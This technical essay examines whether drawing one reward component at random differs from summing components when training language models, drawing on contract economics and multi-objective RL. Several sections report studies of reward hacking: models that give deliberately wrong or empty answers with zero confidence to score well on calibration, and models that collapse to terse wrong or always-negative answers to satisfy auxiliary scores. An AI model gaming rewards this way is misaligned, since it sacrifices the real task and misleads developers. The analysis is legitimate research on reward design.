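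*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for REINFORCE. Reward noise that averages zero leaves the expected gradient correct, and the variance it adds is bounded by a term inversely proportional to the number of sampled episodes. The bound assumes noise of the same size everywhere, whereas the size of the lottery's noise depends on the response. This changes how much variance is added, but the expected gradient is still correct as long as the noise averages zero for each response. Drawing separately for each response matters more in practice, because if a whole batch shares one draw, sampling more responses doesn't average out the noise from that draw, and training needs more batches.

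How much this slows a whole run depends on how precise the result must be. According to *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026), REINFORCE needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ episodes to reach a point where the gradient is no larger than ε, so halving ε takes about sixteen times as many episodes. If the reward components are bounded, the lottery rule should increase the constant factor in that figure but not the exponent. The paper also describes an algorithm with less noisy gradient estimates that needs only about ε⁻³ episodes.

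The effect of the draw's noise is unlikely to stay constant over a training run. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, bounds the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of responses per prompt, times the spread of their rewards, divided by the noise. Offsetting a doubling of the noise therefore takes four times as many responses. Training also tends to make responses more alike, which reduces the spread, but the draw's noise can persist because a policy that always writes A still earns either 2 or 0.

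The lottery rule saves on grading, since it needs only one grade per response instead of K. Timor and colleagues study this kind of choice between a few accurate rewards and many noisy ones on a fixed budget. In the two-response example without a baseline, using two grades on one response gives an update with a variance of about 0.20, while using them on two responses under the lottery rule gives about 0.16. The lottery rule is therefore better if writing a response takes little compute. With the baseline, the sum rule has no variance and is clearly better. On the equivalence view, expensive graders are about the only reason to prefer the lottery rule.

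### What survives the draw

For a policy that maximises average reward, the lottery gives every incentive that the sum gives, at the same strength. In the medical rubric described earlier, a response that omits the critical warning can still tie with one that gives it under the lottery. With two opposite coins, a risk-neutral policy still takes both gambles.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues is an extreme case of this. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to output integers under two opposed reward functions. One gave +1 if every integer had the same parity as the last one in the prompt, −1 if every integer had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other reversed the signs. Ordinary policy-gradient training uses the average of the two, which is zero for every output, and the trained model did no better than the untrained one.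 Drawing one function at random would have produced many nonzero rewards, but they would not have pushed the model in any consistent direction.

### A right answer and an honest confidence

A more practical case comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They wanted language models that answer questions correctly and also state how likely the answer is to be right. Models trained only for correctness lose nothing by guessing and tend to become overconfident. Their reward therefore has two main parts:

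$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second part is the Brier score, a version of the quadratic rule in the earlier confidence example, but here the model also chooses the answer, and that opens a way to cheat. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with zero confidence, is perfectly calibrated. Volunteers in the coordination game used a guess to insure an action, whereas this model would spoil the action to make the guess safe. That is hedging by sacrifice.

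Whether the cheat pays is a matter of arithmetic. An answer with probability p of being right earns, on average,

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The best confidence to state is q = p, which gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving its most likely answer. The logarithmic score, another standard rule for rewarding honest probabilities, adds ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Stating q = p is still best, but the average reward is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

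| Chance the answer is right | Correctness plus Brier score | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a model earns more reward for a deliberately wrong answer than for an honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the break-even chance at 64.8% in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

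The proof in Damani and colleagues shows why the two scores differ. As p rises, the average reward for an honest report changes at a rate equal to the correctness reward minus a gap. The gap is how much more the confidence score penalises a right answer than a wrong one when the stated confidence is p. For the Brier score the gap is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is always enough to offset it. For the log score the gap is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. So however large the correctness reward is, the model earns more on average from an answer that is certainly wrong than from one that is sufficiently unlikely to be right.

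If the software instead draws one of the two components at random and doubles it, the average rewards stay the same. With the log score, an honest answer at even odds earns 2 or 0 when correctness is drawn, for an average of 1. When confidence is drawn, it earns 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39. The overall average is −0.19, as before, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0 whichever component is drawn. Without the doubling, the honest average would be about −0.10, still below zero. The Brier score also keeps its ranking, so the random draw doesn't fix the log-score reward or harm the Brier one.

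The economists' theorem does not help here, because the choice of answer affects both scores. When only the confidence score is paid, a deliberately wrong answer is the best available response, even with the Brier score. Half of the lottery's updates therefore push the model towards giving up and the other half push it away, and the balance between them is the same as under the sum rule.

That balance depends on getting the probabilities right. Suppose a designer drew the Brier component twice as often as the correctness component and forgot to divide each by its chance of selection. The average reward would be proportional to p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. The model would then gain by giving up on hard questions, which it wouldn't if the two components were simply added. Timor and colleagues show that sampling more episodes doesn't remove this kind of systematic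 error.

### What trained models did

Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two separate paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the training examples and both from another third, so that the model would also be trained on questions it couldn't reliably answer. They compared training for correctness alone with training for correctness plus the Brier score. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

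Accuracy hardly changed when the Brier score was added to the correctness reward, going from 63.0% to 62.1%, while the calibration gap fell from 0.37 to 0.03. In mathematics, accuracy went from 72.9% to 72.7%, and the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Stable accuracy is expected from p², since adding the Brier score gives the model no reason to answer worse.

The log score was tested on a task with a lot of unavoidable uncertainty. The model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and must either predict the next draw or output −1 with zero confidence. When trained with the Brier score, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. When trained with the log score, it output −1 almost every time, which left it with 0% accuracy and perfect calibration.

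On the paragraph questions, however, the log score did little harm. Accuracy was 59.5%, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate errors. Some of the effect may have been hidden because the test questions came with both relevant paragraphs, which is when giving up is least advantageous. Tan and colleagues later found deliberate errors in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a similar set of questions with some paragraphs removed. They split the results by difficulty and included a reward that counts the Brier score twice, which puts the break-even point at 50%.

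| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Plus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Plus Brier score, counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative losses are greatest on hard questions, where an honest attempt is worth least. The log score, with its higher break-even point, does more damage than the doubled Brier score. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. The results don't fit the theory perfectly. On one set of mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, although under the theory the doubled Brier score should do less damage. On the original paragraph questions, with nothing removed, the log score lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

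Damani and colleagues took the model they had already trained for correctness and continued training it with only the Brier score, which rewards well-calibrated confidence. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to zero, as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with no confidence in them. When they instead applied the reward only to the part of the output that analyses and states the confidence, leaving the answer out of the update, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration gap of 0.08. This restores the separation between the two choices that the economists' theorem relies on by changing which words the reward affects, which a random draw doesn't do.

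None of these runs used a lottery, but they support the premise of the equivalence argument, that trained policies roughly follow average reward, even when the result is a useless model. If the argument is right, the log score would cause the same collapse under the lottery rule, given enough samples to overcome the noise. Training one model under each rule on the five-option task would test this with little compute.

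### What the equality needs

The derivation relies on reward entering the update as a plain multiplier, so it need not hold for non-linear methods such as GRPO. GX-Chen and colleagues deliberately make their objective non-linear. Their method samples several responses, draws a reward function, and counts only the best response under that function. Suppose a policy writes A and B equally often and the method samples two responses. Half the time it gets one of each, and the better one earns 2 whichever component is drawn. The rest of the time it gets two copies of the same response, and the score averages 1 over the possible draws. The policy scores 1.5 on average, while a policy that only writes A scores 1. If the method used the total instead of a draw, both policies would score 1. A random reward can therefore change what a policy learns, but in this example the change depends on using a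 different objective.

The experiments on confidence stay close to the linear case, because both groups of researchers left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Many developers keep this step, and some normalise each component separately before adding them, as Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes for a video generator.

The policy must also be unable to see or influence the draw. The derivation averages over k while holding the response fixed, which is valid only if the response doesn't depend on k.

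Finally, the objective has to be average reward only. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) identifies the conditions a set of goals must meet before maximising expected total reward can represent it, and the independence axiom is one of them. Independence isn't enough to make the two rules equivalent, because the square-root agent obeys it and still chooses differently under each rule. The rules are equivalent only if the agent values every additional unit of reward equally, or if the policy has no preferences about reward and the training algorithm weighs every unit equally.

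## The case that a lottery creates hedging

The two rules are not equivalent for a risk-averse agent, and the draw can create hedging as well as remove it. Because the agent doesn't know which score will count, it can protect itself by earning a little on all of them, as it does by writing response C. The theory of this kind of self-insurance comes from economists who study how to pay people whose jobs have several parts.

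### Paying for a job with several parts

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, try to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for measured results. They argue that pay directs people's attention as well as making them work harder. Critics of paying teachers by test scores, for example, fear that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A homeowner has the same problem with a builder if timely completion is easy to measure but care and attention to detail are not. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract in their model is a flat fee, even when the builder is risk-neutral.

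The trouble arises because the tasks compete. As a benchmark, Holmstrom and Milgrom take a case where effort on one task doesn't make effort on another more costly, and where the errors in measuring the tasks are independent. The best rate of pay for task i is then

$$\alpha_i = \frac{B_i}{1 + \gamma\, C_{ii}\, \sigma_i^2},$$

where B_i is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the task, γ is the worker's risk aversion, C_ii is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly, and σ_i² is the variance of the measurement error. No other task's cost or noise appears in the formula, so the employer can set each rate separately. When tasks draw on the same attention, this no longer works. An employer who wants more of one task must then either pay more for it or pay less for its rivals.

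### A worker who knows which task is easier

Ederer and colleagues add private knowledge to this model. There are two tasks and two equally common types of worker, one of whom finds task 1 easier while the other finds task 2 easier. Workers know their own type, but the employer can't tell them apart. If a worker puts effort e_E into the easier task and e_H into the harder one, the cost is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_E + \lambda\, e_H)^2, \qquad \lambda \ge 1.$$

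A unit of effort on the harder task is λ times as costly as one on the easier task, and effort on either makes further effort on both more costly. The employer's benefit is

$$\frac{\delta \cdot \min(e_E, e_H) + \max(e_E, e_H)}{\delta + 1}.$$

When δ = 1, the employer cares only about total effort. As δ grows, the task that gets less effort matters more, and once δ exceeds λ, equal effort on both tasks is efficient.

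Suppose the employer announces the same rate of pay for both tasks. A unit of effort earns the same on either, but is λ times as burdensome on the harder one, so the worker does only the easier task, even if λ is 1.01. An employer who knew which task the worker found harder could pay λ times as much for it, which would leave the worker indifferent and willing to divide effort between the two. But if the employer offers one such contract for each type of worker and lets workers choose, someone who finds task 1 easier takes the contract that pays extra for task 1 and does only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of linear contracts with known rates can get both types to work on both tasks.

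They compare this to the law school rankings of the magazine *U.S. News*, which published its weights of 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for job placement and 15% for resources. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their placement figures.

### What the draw changes

The version closest to the lottery rule is the simplest scheme in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2009), an early draft of the same work. A fair draw selects one task, which pays at a rate β, and the other task pays nothing. The worker chooses how to work before learning which task pays.

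A worker who has concentrated on the easier task earns little if the draw picks the harder one. A risk-averse person values an extra dollar more when poor, so effort on the harder task has an added attraction, because it pays off exactly when money is scarce. The worker shifts effort towards the harder task until a dollar in the poor outcome is worth λ times a dollar in the rich one, which just makes up for the higher cost. With the exponential utility function that the model uses, this gives

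$$e^{\gamma \beta (e_E - e_H)} = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_E - e_H = \frac{\ln \lambda}{\gamma \beta}.$$

The gap between the two efforts is therefore smaller when the tasks are closer in difficulty, the worker is more risk-averse, or the stakes are higher.

Suppose λ is 1.2. The known scheme pays 0.5 per unit on each task, and the random scheme pays 1 per unit on whichever task is drawn, so the average rates are equal. The last column shows the benefit to an employer with δ = 2, before wages.

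| Scheme | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Total effort | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks pay, any γ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| One task drawn, γ = 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| One task drawn, γ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| One task drawn, γ = 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| One task drawn, γ = 16 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

A risk-neutral worker (γ = 0) ignores the draw, as the equivalence argument implies. Slight risk aversion isn't enough either, because in this example the worker puts no effort into the harder task until γ exceeds about 0.4. Above that level, the draw leads the worker to balance effort between the tasks, but total effort falls by up to a sixth. An employer who cared only about total effort would do better to pay for both tasks.

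### Choosing the paid task after seeing the results

An employer could also wait for the results and then decide which task to pay for. Because the employer wants to keep wages down, the worker expects to be paid for whichever task went worse. This gives the worker a second reason to balance effort, since putting more into a favourite task makes it less likely that pay will depend on that task. Ederer and colleagues report that this scheme produces more even effort than a random draw does, for the same total cost of effort. It also exposes the worker to less risk, so the employer does at least as well as with a draw.

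For the blood-test menu, the scheme would score each response with both graders and set the reward to twice the lower score. Responses A and B would earn 0 and response C would earn 0.8, so even a risk-neutral agent would write C. This differs from the lottery rule because the average reward no longer equals the sum of the two scores. Choosing a component at random after grading doesn't change the policy's objective, but letting the scores influence the choice does.

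### When hidden pay beats known pay

Uncertain pay has a cost, because a risk-averse worker demands higher wages to accept it. Known pay is therefore better for the employer whenever the draw fails to buy a more valuable mix of effort. Ederer and colleagues prove that this is so if any of the following holds:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker finds both tasks equally easy, and the measurement errors aren't perfectly correlated.
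- The worker isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks under the draw.
- The employer's desire for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference between tasks (δ ≤ λ).

The draw is also better in three other settings, provided the employer values balance enough. In the first, the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other. Known pay still leads such a worker to focus on a single task, while under the draw the worker gives up almost nothing by balancing. In the second, the worker is very risk-averse and performance is measured precisely. In the third, the measurement errors are either tiny or almost perfectly correlated, so paying for both tasks would do little to average them out. In all three, the employer does nearly as well as if it knew the worker's type. The 2009 draft has similar results for both kinds of random contract, whether the employer selects the paid task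 before or after seeing the results.

Training doesn't require a policy's agreement, so a developer doesn't have to pay extra for the risk a lottery creates. The drawback is noisier updates instead. But the conditions on risk aversion and on the value of balance don't depend on wages, and they matter for a language model too.

### The compromise on the menu

On the blood-test menu, where A scores (1, 0) and C scores (0.4, 0.4), the square-root agent writes A under the sum rule (a utility of 1 against 0.894) but C under the lottery rule (0.894 against 0.707). The lottery was meant to remove compromises like C, but here it produces one. Under the lottery rule, the agent also prefers to A any response that scores more than 0.25 with both graders, even if the total is barely more than half of A's.

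*Hedging as Reward Augmentation in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, by Bhattacharjya and Marinescu, gives a definition that can be used to measure how much of C's appeal comes from hedging. The certain equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds equally good. The value of a hedge is the certain equivalent of two rewards held together, minus the certain equivalents of each held alone. Under the lottery rule, C's thoroughness score alone pays 0.8 or nothing, which this agent finds as good as a sure 0.2. The same is true of its brevity score. Together they pay a sure 0.8, so the hedge is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. Response A has no hedge value because its brevity score never pays anything. Under the sum rule, C has none either, because each score pays a sure 0.4, so the hedge comes entirely from the draw. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu prove that any hedge has zero value for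 a risk-neutral agent.

The result depends on how risk-averse the agent is. If its utility is x^a, where a = 0.5 gives the square root and a = 1 gives risk neutrality, the agent goes back to writing A once a exceeds about 0.76. The result also depends on how much the undrawn component still counts. Ederer and colleagues allow the undrawn task to keep a fraction of the drawn task's reward rate. On this menu, with the average reward held equal to the sum, the square-root agent goes back to A if that fraction is more than one ninth. They also find that, in a job with many tasks, rewarding more of them at once similarly weakens the incentive to balance them. A method like *Rubric Dropout*, which keeps several criteria at each step, should therefore create less hedging than a draw that keeps only one.

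### Pass-or-fail scores

The compromise also requires graded scores. Ederer and colleagues point out that their mechanism would have no effect in an earlier model where each task either succeeds or fails. Effort in that model changes the chance of a reward but not its size, so the worker can't make a bad outcome less bad.

Suppose the two graders only pass or fail a response, and C has a 40% chance of passing with each. Under the lottery rule every response now earns either 2 or 0, so the agent chooses the response with the best chance of earning 2. C's chance is 40%, which gives a utility of 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57. A always passes with one grader and always fails with the other, so its chance is 50% and its utility is still 0.71. The agent therefore writes A. Likewise, if the software draws one criterion from a rubric of equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, even a very risk-averse agent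 does best by satisfying as many as it can.

In this setting, the sum rule can distort the agent's choice. Suppose response D has a 55% chance of passing with each grader, independently. Its average total is 1.1, which is higher than A's certain 1. Under the sum rule, D earns 2 about 30% of the time, 1 about half the time and otherwise nothing. Its utility is 0.92 against A's 1, so the square-root agent writes A. Under the lottery rule, D has a utility of 0.78 against A's 0.71, so the agent writes D. The lottery removes the distortion even though a single response determines both scores.

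### Why the pay-one theorem allows this

The theorem of Azrieli and colleagues doesn't cover the blood-test menu, because one response determines both scores and statewise monotonicity can't rank A against C. Ederer and colleagues' worker is in a similar position, because effort on one task tires the worker even when the other task is drawn and that effort earns nothing. A worker with the exponential utility function would therefore hedge even under Holmstrom and Milgrom's benchmark assumption that effort on one task doesn't make effort on the other more tiring. The theorem applies only if a choice about one component leaves the agent no better or worse off when another component is drawn.

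The two results are compatible. Drawing one reward component at random stops one coin bet from insuring another, but it also adds a risk within each response, which the agent can reduce only by changing that response.

### One prompt or many

When several graders score one response to one prompt, some components are close to separable, like format and correctness, while others are coupled, like accuracy and brevity. The theorem applies if the policy could raise each score to the level it would reach alone without lowering any other. If it couldn't, and the scores vary by degree, Ederer and colleagues' model is the better guide for a risk-averse policy.

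Separate prompts are closer to the economists' menus. The answer to a medical question doesn't change the score for a later mathematics problem, so if only one of the two counted, the policy would have no reason to answer either differently. If both counted, a policy that was risk-averse about its total reward could have a reason to hedge. The strength of that reason depends on whether the rewards are related. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu illustrate this with two players, one the favourite at fencing and the other at golf, who toss a coin to decide which sport to play for $1,000. If they agree to play the other sport afterwards, the second game partly insures the first, and the hedge is worth about $130 to one player and $100 to the other. If they toss again for the second game, the hedge is worth nothing, because the players have exponential utility, for which a hedge always has zero value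 when the rewards are independent.

A shared budget couples separate questions again. Suppose an agent has a fixed number of words for two questions, and its score on each is proportional to the words it spends there. The first question yields 20% more per word, so spending everything on it scores (1.2, 0), while spending everything on the second scores (0, 1). Under the sum rule, any agent whose utility rises with reward spends every word on the first question. Under the lottery rule, the square-root agent spends 55% of its words on the first question and 45% on the second, and scores about (0.65, 0.45).

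Prompts are also coupled through the network's shared parameters, so an update made for one prompt can change the answers to others. This interference can occur without any choice, whereas both economic models describe an agent choosing among options fixed in advance. It may well lower the reward on one component while raising it on another, but it gives the policy no incentive to hedge.

### When the designer wants balance

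In the word-budget example, the lottery lowers the total from 1.2 to about 1.11 but gets both questions answered, a trade many designers would accept. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of the syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. In 2004 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood similarly argued for more randomness in assessing English hospitals, which had been gaming a published list of performance indicators.

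The employer's benefit formula also applies to the blood test. C is worth 0.4 to the designer and A is worth 1/(δ + 1), so C is the better response if δ is above 1.5, that is, if the weaker quality matters more than 1.5 times as much as the stronger one. This may be true for a patient who needs an explanation that is both reasonably complete and reasonably short. But in that case the sum was already the wrong measure of what the designer wanted, and the lottery corrects it only if the policy happens to be risk-averse enough.

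A more direct remedy is available. Ederer and colleagues note that for any of their random schemes, some known but nonlinear formula would give the worker the same incentives at a lower wage. They prefer the draw because such formulas are complicated and people respond to them less reliably. Software that computes rewards has no such difficulty. For two components, the reward

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{r_1} + \sqrt{r_2}\right)^2$$

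gives A and B 0.5 each and C 0.8, which are exactly the sure amounts that the square-root agent finds as good as each response under the lottery. A policy trained on this formula would favour C even if it were risk-neutral, and the updates would carry no noise from a draw.

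## The case that treating components as interchangeable is the fault

The sum rule and the lottery rule differ in risk, but both let a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. Drawing one component at random can't change this, because the factor K keeps each response's average reward equal to its total. A designer who wants a correct answer has no use for a short wrong one, yet both rules reward it for being short. On this view, the fault is treating components as interchangeable, and the choice between adding and drawing matters much less.

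### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning study policies that must serve several reward functions at once, and their basic standard is Pareto optimality. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that one policy dominates another if its average is at least as high on every component and strictly higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Many policies usually meet this standard, so a designer needs a way to choose among them, commonly a weighted sum of the components.

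Any fixed set of weights turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), the policies that score highest under some choice of weights make up the convex hull. On a graph with one component on each axis, this is the outer edge of the available averages. In the blood-test menu, A sits at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), and the edge is the straight line between them. C, at (0.4, 0.4), lies below that line, so it doesn't score highest under any weights. If thoroughness has weight w and brevity 1 − w, then A earns w, B earns 1 − w and C earns 0.4, and the larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5.

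This is a loss only if the policy can't randomise. A policy that writes A and B equally often averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates C. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may randomise. If the policy must always give the same response to the same prompt, C is Pareto optimal because neither A nor B beats it on both scores, but weighted sums miss it. Language models sample their responses during training, so they can normally randomise.

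Even then, the weights give poor control. At w = 0.51 the best policy always writes A, and at 0.49 it always writes B. At exactly 0.5, A, B and every mixture of them tie, so a designer who wants the even mixture can't get it by choosing weights. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation instead, which picks the policy with the smallest value of

$$\max_i \; \lambda_i\,(V_i^{*} - V_i^{\pi}),$$

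where V_i^π is the policy's average on component i, V_i* is the best average available on that component, and λ_i is its weight. Only the worst weighted shortfall counts, so a surplus elsewhere can't offset it. On the menu, a policy that writes A with probability p falls short by 1 − p on thoroughness and by p on brevity. If the two weights add up to 1, the weighted shortfalls are equal when p is the weight on thoroughness. A weight of 0.7 therefore produces A 70% of the time.

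Designers usually find weights by trial and error. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe engineers who train an agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the weights until the result seems acceptable. They object that this search is partly blind, since doubling the weight on a reservoir's electricity output doesn't double the output. They also object that it leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that belong to someone else, such as the government that owns the reservoir. A single total also hides the reasons for a choice. If a household robot breaks a vase, separate scores might show that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%, while the total would show only that swerving was worth 3.451 points less.

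### Utility of averages and utility of each response

Suppose a blood-test explanation is only as good as the lower of its two scores. A designer could average each score across the policy's responses and take the lower average, or take the lower score for each response and average those. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call the first the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. The two are always equal when the scores are combined in a weighted sum, but they can differ when only the lower score counts.

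| Policy | Average total | Lower of the two averages | Average of the lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B, equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mixture is the best policy when judged on averages, but C is best when responses are compared one by one. The sum and the lottery both rank C last, with the other three policies tied.

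Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter who cares about cost, speed and comfort. Someone who makes the same journey every day might be content to balance these over a month, while someone else might want every trip to be tolerable. Under the mixture, half the patients get a full page and the other half get a single line. Each patient reads only one explanation of one blood test, so a balanced average doesn't help either group. The designer should therefore judge each response separately, and prefer C. A balance on average would be enough for something that all users share, such as total computing time.

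The measure based on averages also gives A and B a value of 0 each, but a coin flip between them a value of 0.5. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a coin flip between two equally good things is exactly as good as either. No reward that depends only on the response can reproduce this ranking, because a policy's average reward is linear in the probabilities of its responses.

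### A model in which the easy score wins

In the medical rubric described earlier, three easy criteria made up for a missing warning. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, examine when this kind of substitution takes over a whole policy. They model a single prompt with a primary score, such as correctness, and an auxiliary score, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. The policy has three possible actions, with these chances of earning each combination of scores:

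| Action | Both | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for the auxiliary score | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Aim for the primary score | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Aim for nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The parameter η measures how compatible the two scores are, and ρ measures how often an attempt at the primary task succeeds when the response doesn't satisfy both. A policy that aims for the auxiliary score is certain to get it, but getting the primary score depends partly on chance.

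The paper's first theorem covers every rule, including the sum, that treats the two scores symmetrically, never gives a lower reward when a score rises, and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. Under any such rule, if η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of aiming for the auxiliary score to 1 from any starting policy. The proof uses the average update at each step, without sampling noise.

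The main idea is to compare the two useful actions under the same random draws. With probability η, both actions satisfy both scores and earn the same reward. Otherwise, the auxiliary action, which aims for the auxiliary score, always earns the reward for a single success, while the primary action, which aims for the primary score, earns it only with probability ρ. The auxiliary action therefore never earns less and sometimes earns more. If the other responses in a group stay the same, GRPO's advantage rises with a response's own reward, so the auxiliary action also has the higher average advantage. The probability of the action that earns nothing falls to zero. The remaining two advantages, weighted by probability, must then sum to zero, because GRPO measures every response against the group's mean. The auxiliary action's advantage is therefore positive and the primary action's is negative,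 so the policy drifts to the auxiliary action.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a policy that aims for correctness is right 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, for an average total of 1.01. A policy that aims for brevity is always brief and is right 10% of the time, for a total of 1.1. Switching from the first to the second therefore raises the total, although it loses 81 correct answers per hundred responses and gains 90 short ones. Li and colleagues computed how training would proceed with these values, starting from a policy that aimed for correctness 45% of the time and brevity 5% of the time. The policy first moved towards correctness, then reversed, and after about 10,000 updates it aimed for brevity 99% of the time. With η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, one starting policy takes a million updates to reach that point, many more than most training runs contain.

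The result doesn't depend on GRPO. The auxiliary action has a higher average total reward, by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so plain policy gradient also settles on that action. The lottery rule has the same averages, so it would lead plain policy gradient to the same action.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much the designer values each kind of success. If a primary success is worth w_P to the designer and an auxiliary one is worth w_A, the designer would have preferred the other action only when ρ·w_P is greater than w_A. A designer who values the two equally would not have preferred it.

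### Short wrong answers

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two small open-weight models from Alibaba. They trained both models on hard mathematics problems, with responses limited to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The primary score was 1 for a correct final answer, and the auxiliary score was 1 for a response under 200 tokens. The table gives results on 1,498 new problems. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right.

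| Reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: tokens | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Constraint on brevity | 0.140 | 9 | 0.222 | 9 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

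One of the problems is to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. The 1.7B model trained for correctness alone worked out the correct answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The model trained on the sum gave only the answer 1.

This model earned a higher summed reward than the models that could still solve problems. It gave short responses every time and was right on 11.9% of single attempts, for an average total of 1.12. The gated model's total was 0.83, and that of the model trained only for correctness was 0.42. So training had largely produced what the sum rewarded. But with Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta, GRPO reached a lower total than the sum allowed. The model collapsed to bare answers that were right less than 30% of the time. Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, used the same sum and produced a model that reasoned briefly and was right about 55%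 of the time. Nearly all of that model's responses were still short, so its total was higher.

Other auxiliary scores did more damage. In one test, Li and colleagues imitated a faulty grader by rewarding any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. The 1.7B model trained on the sum gave negative answers 99.9% of the time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.026. In programming, a score for running in under 60 milliseconds cut its pass@4 from 0.325 to 0.096. A score for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, cut it to zero. With the negative-answer score, the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did about as well as its counterpart trained only on correctness for most of the run, then fell from about 71% accuracy to 4%.

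All these auxiliary scores were artificial, and each had a sharp threshold that a model could meet without attempting the task. A penalty that grows gradually with length might be harder to exploit. But a developer might plausibly add something like the brevity target, and many of the problems have short correct solutions.

### Why a smaller weight mostly delays the collapse

Giving brevity less weight can correct a sum that overvalues it. In the two-score model with plain policy gradient, this works as long as the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight is below ρ, which varies from prompt to prompt. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, brevity must have less than a hundredth of the weight of correctness.

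GRPO makes matters worse on hard problems. In a group of eight wrong responses where only one is short, the short one receives the auxiliary weight as its reward and the rest receive 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the short response gets an advantage of about 2.5 whether the weight is 1 or 0.001. The weight matters only when the group also contains a correct answer, which is rare on hard problems. If one of the seven long responses had been correct, and brevity counted for a tenth as much as correctness, the short response would have had an advantage of about −0.1.

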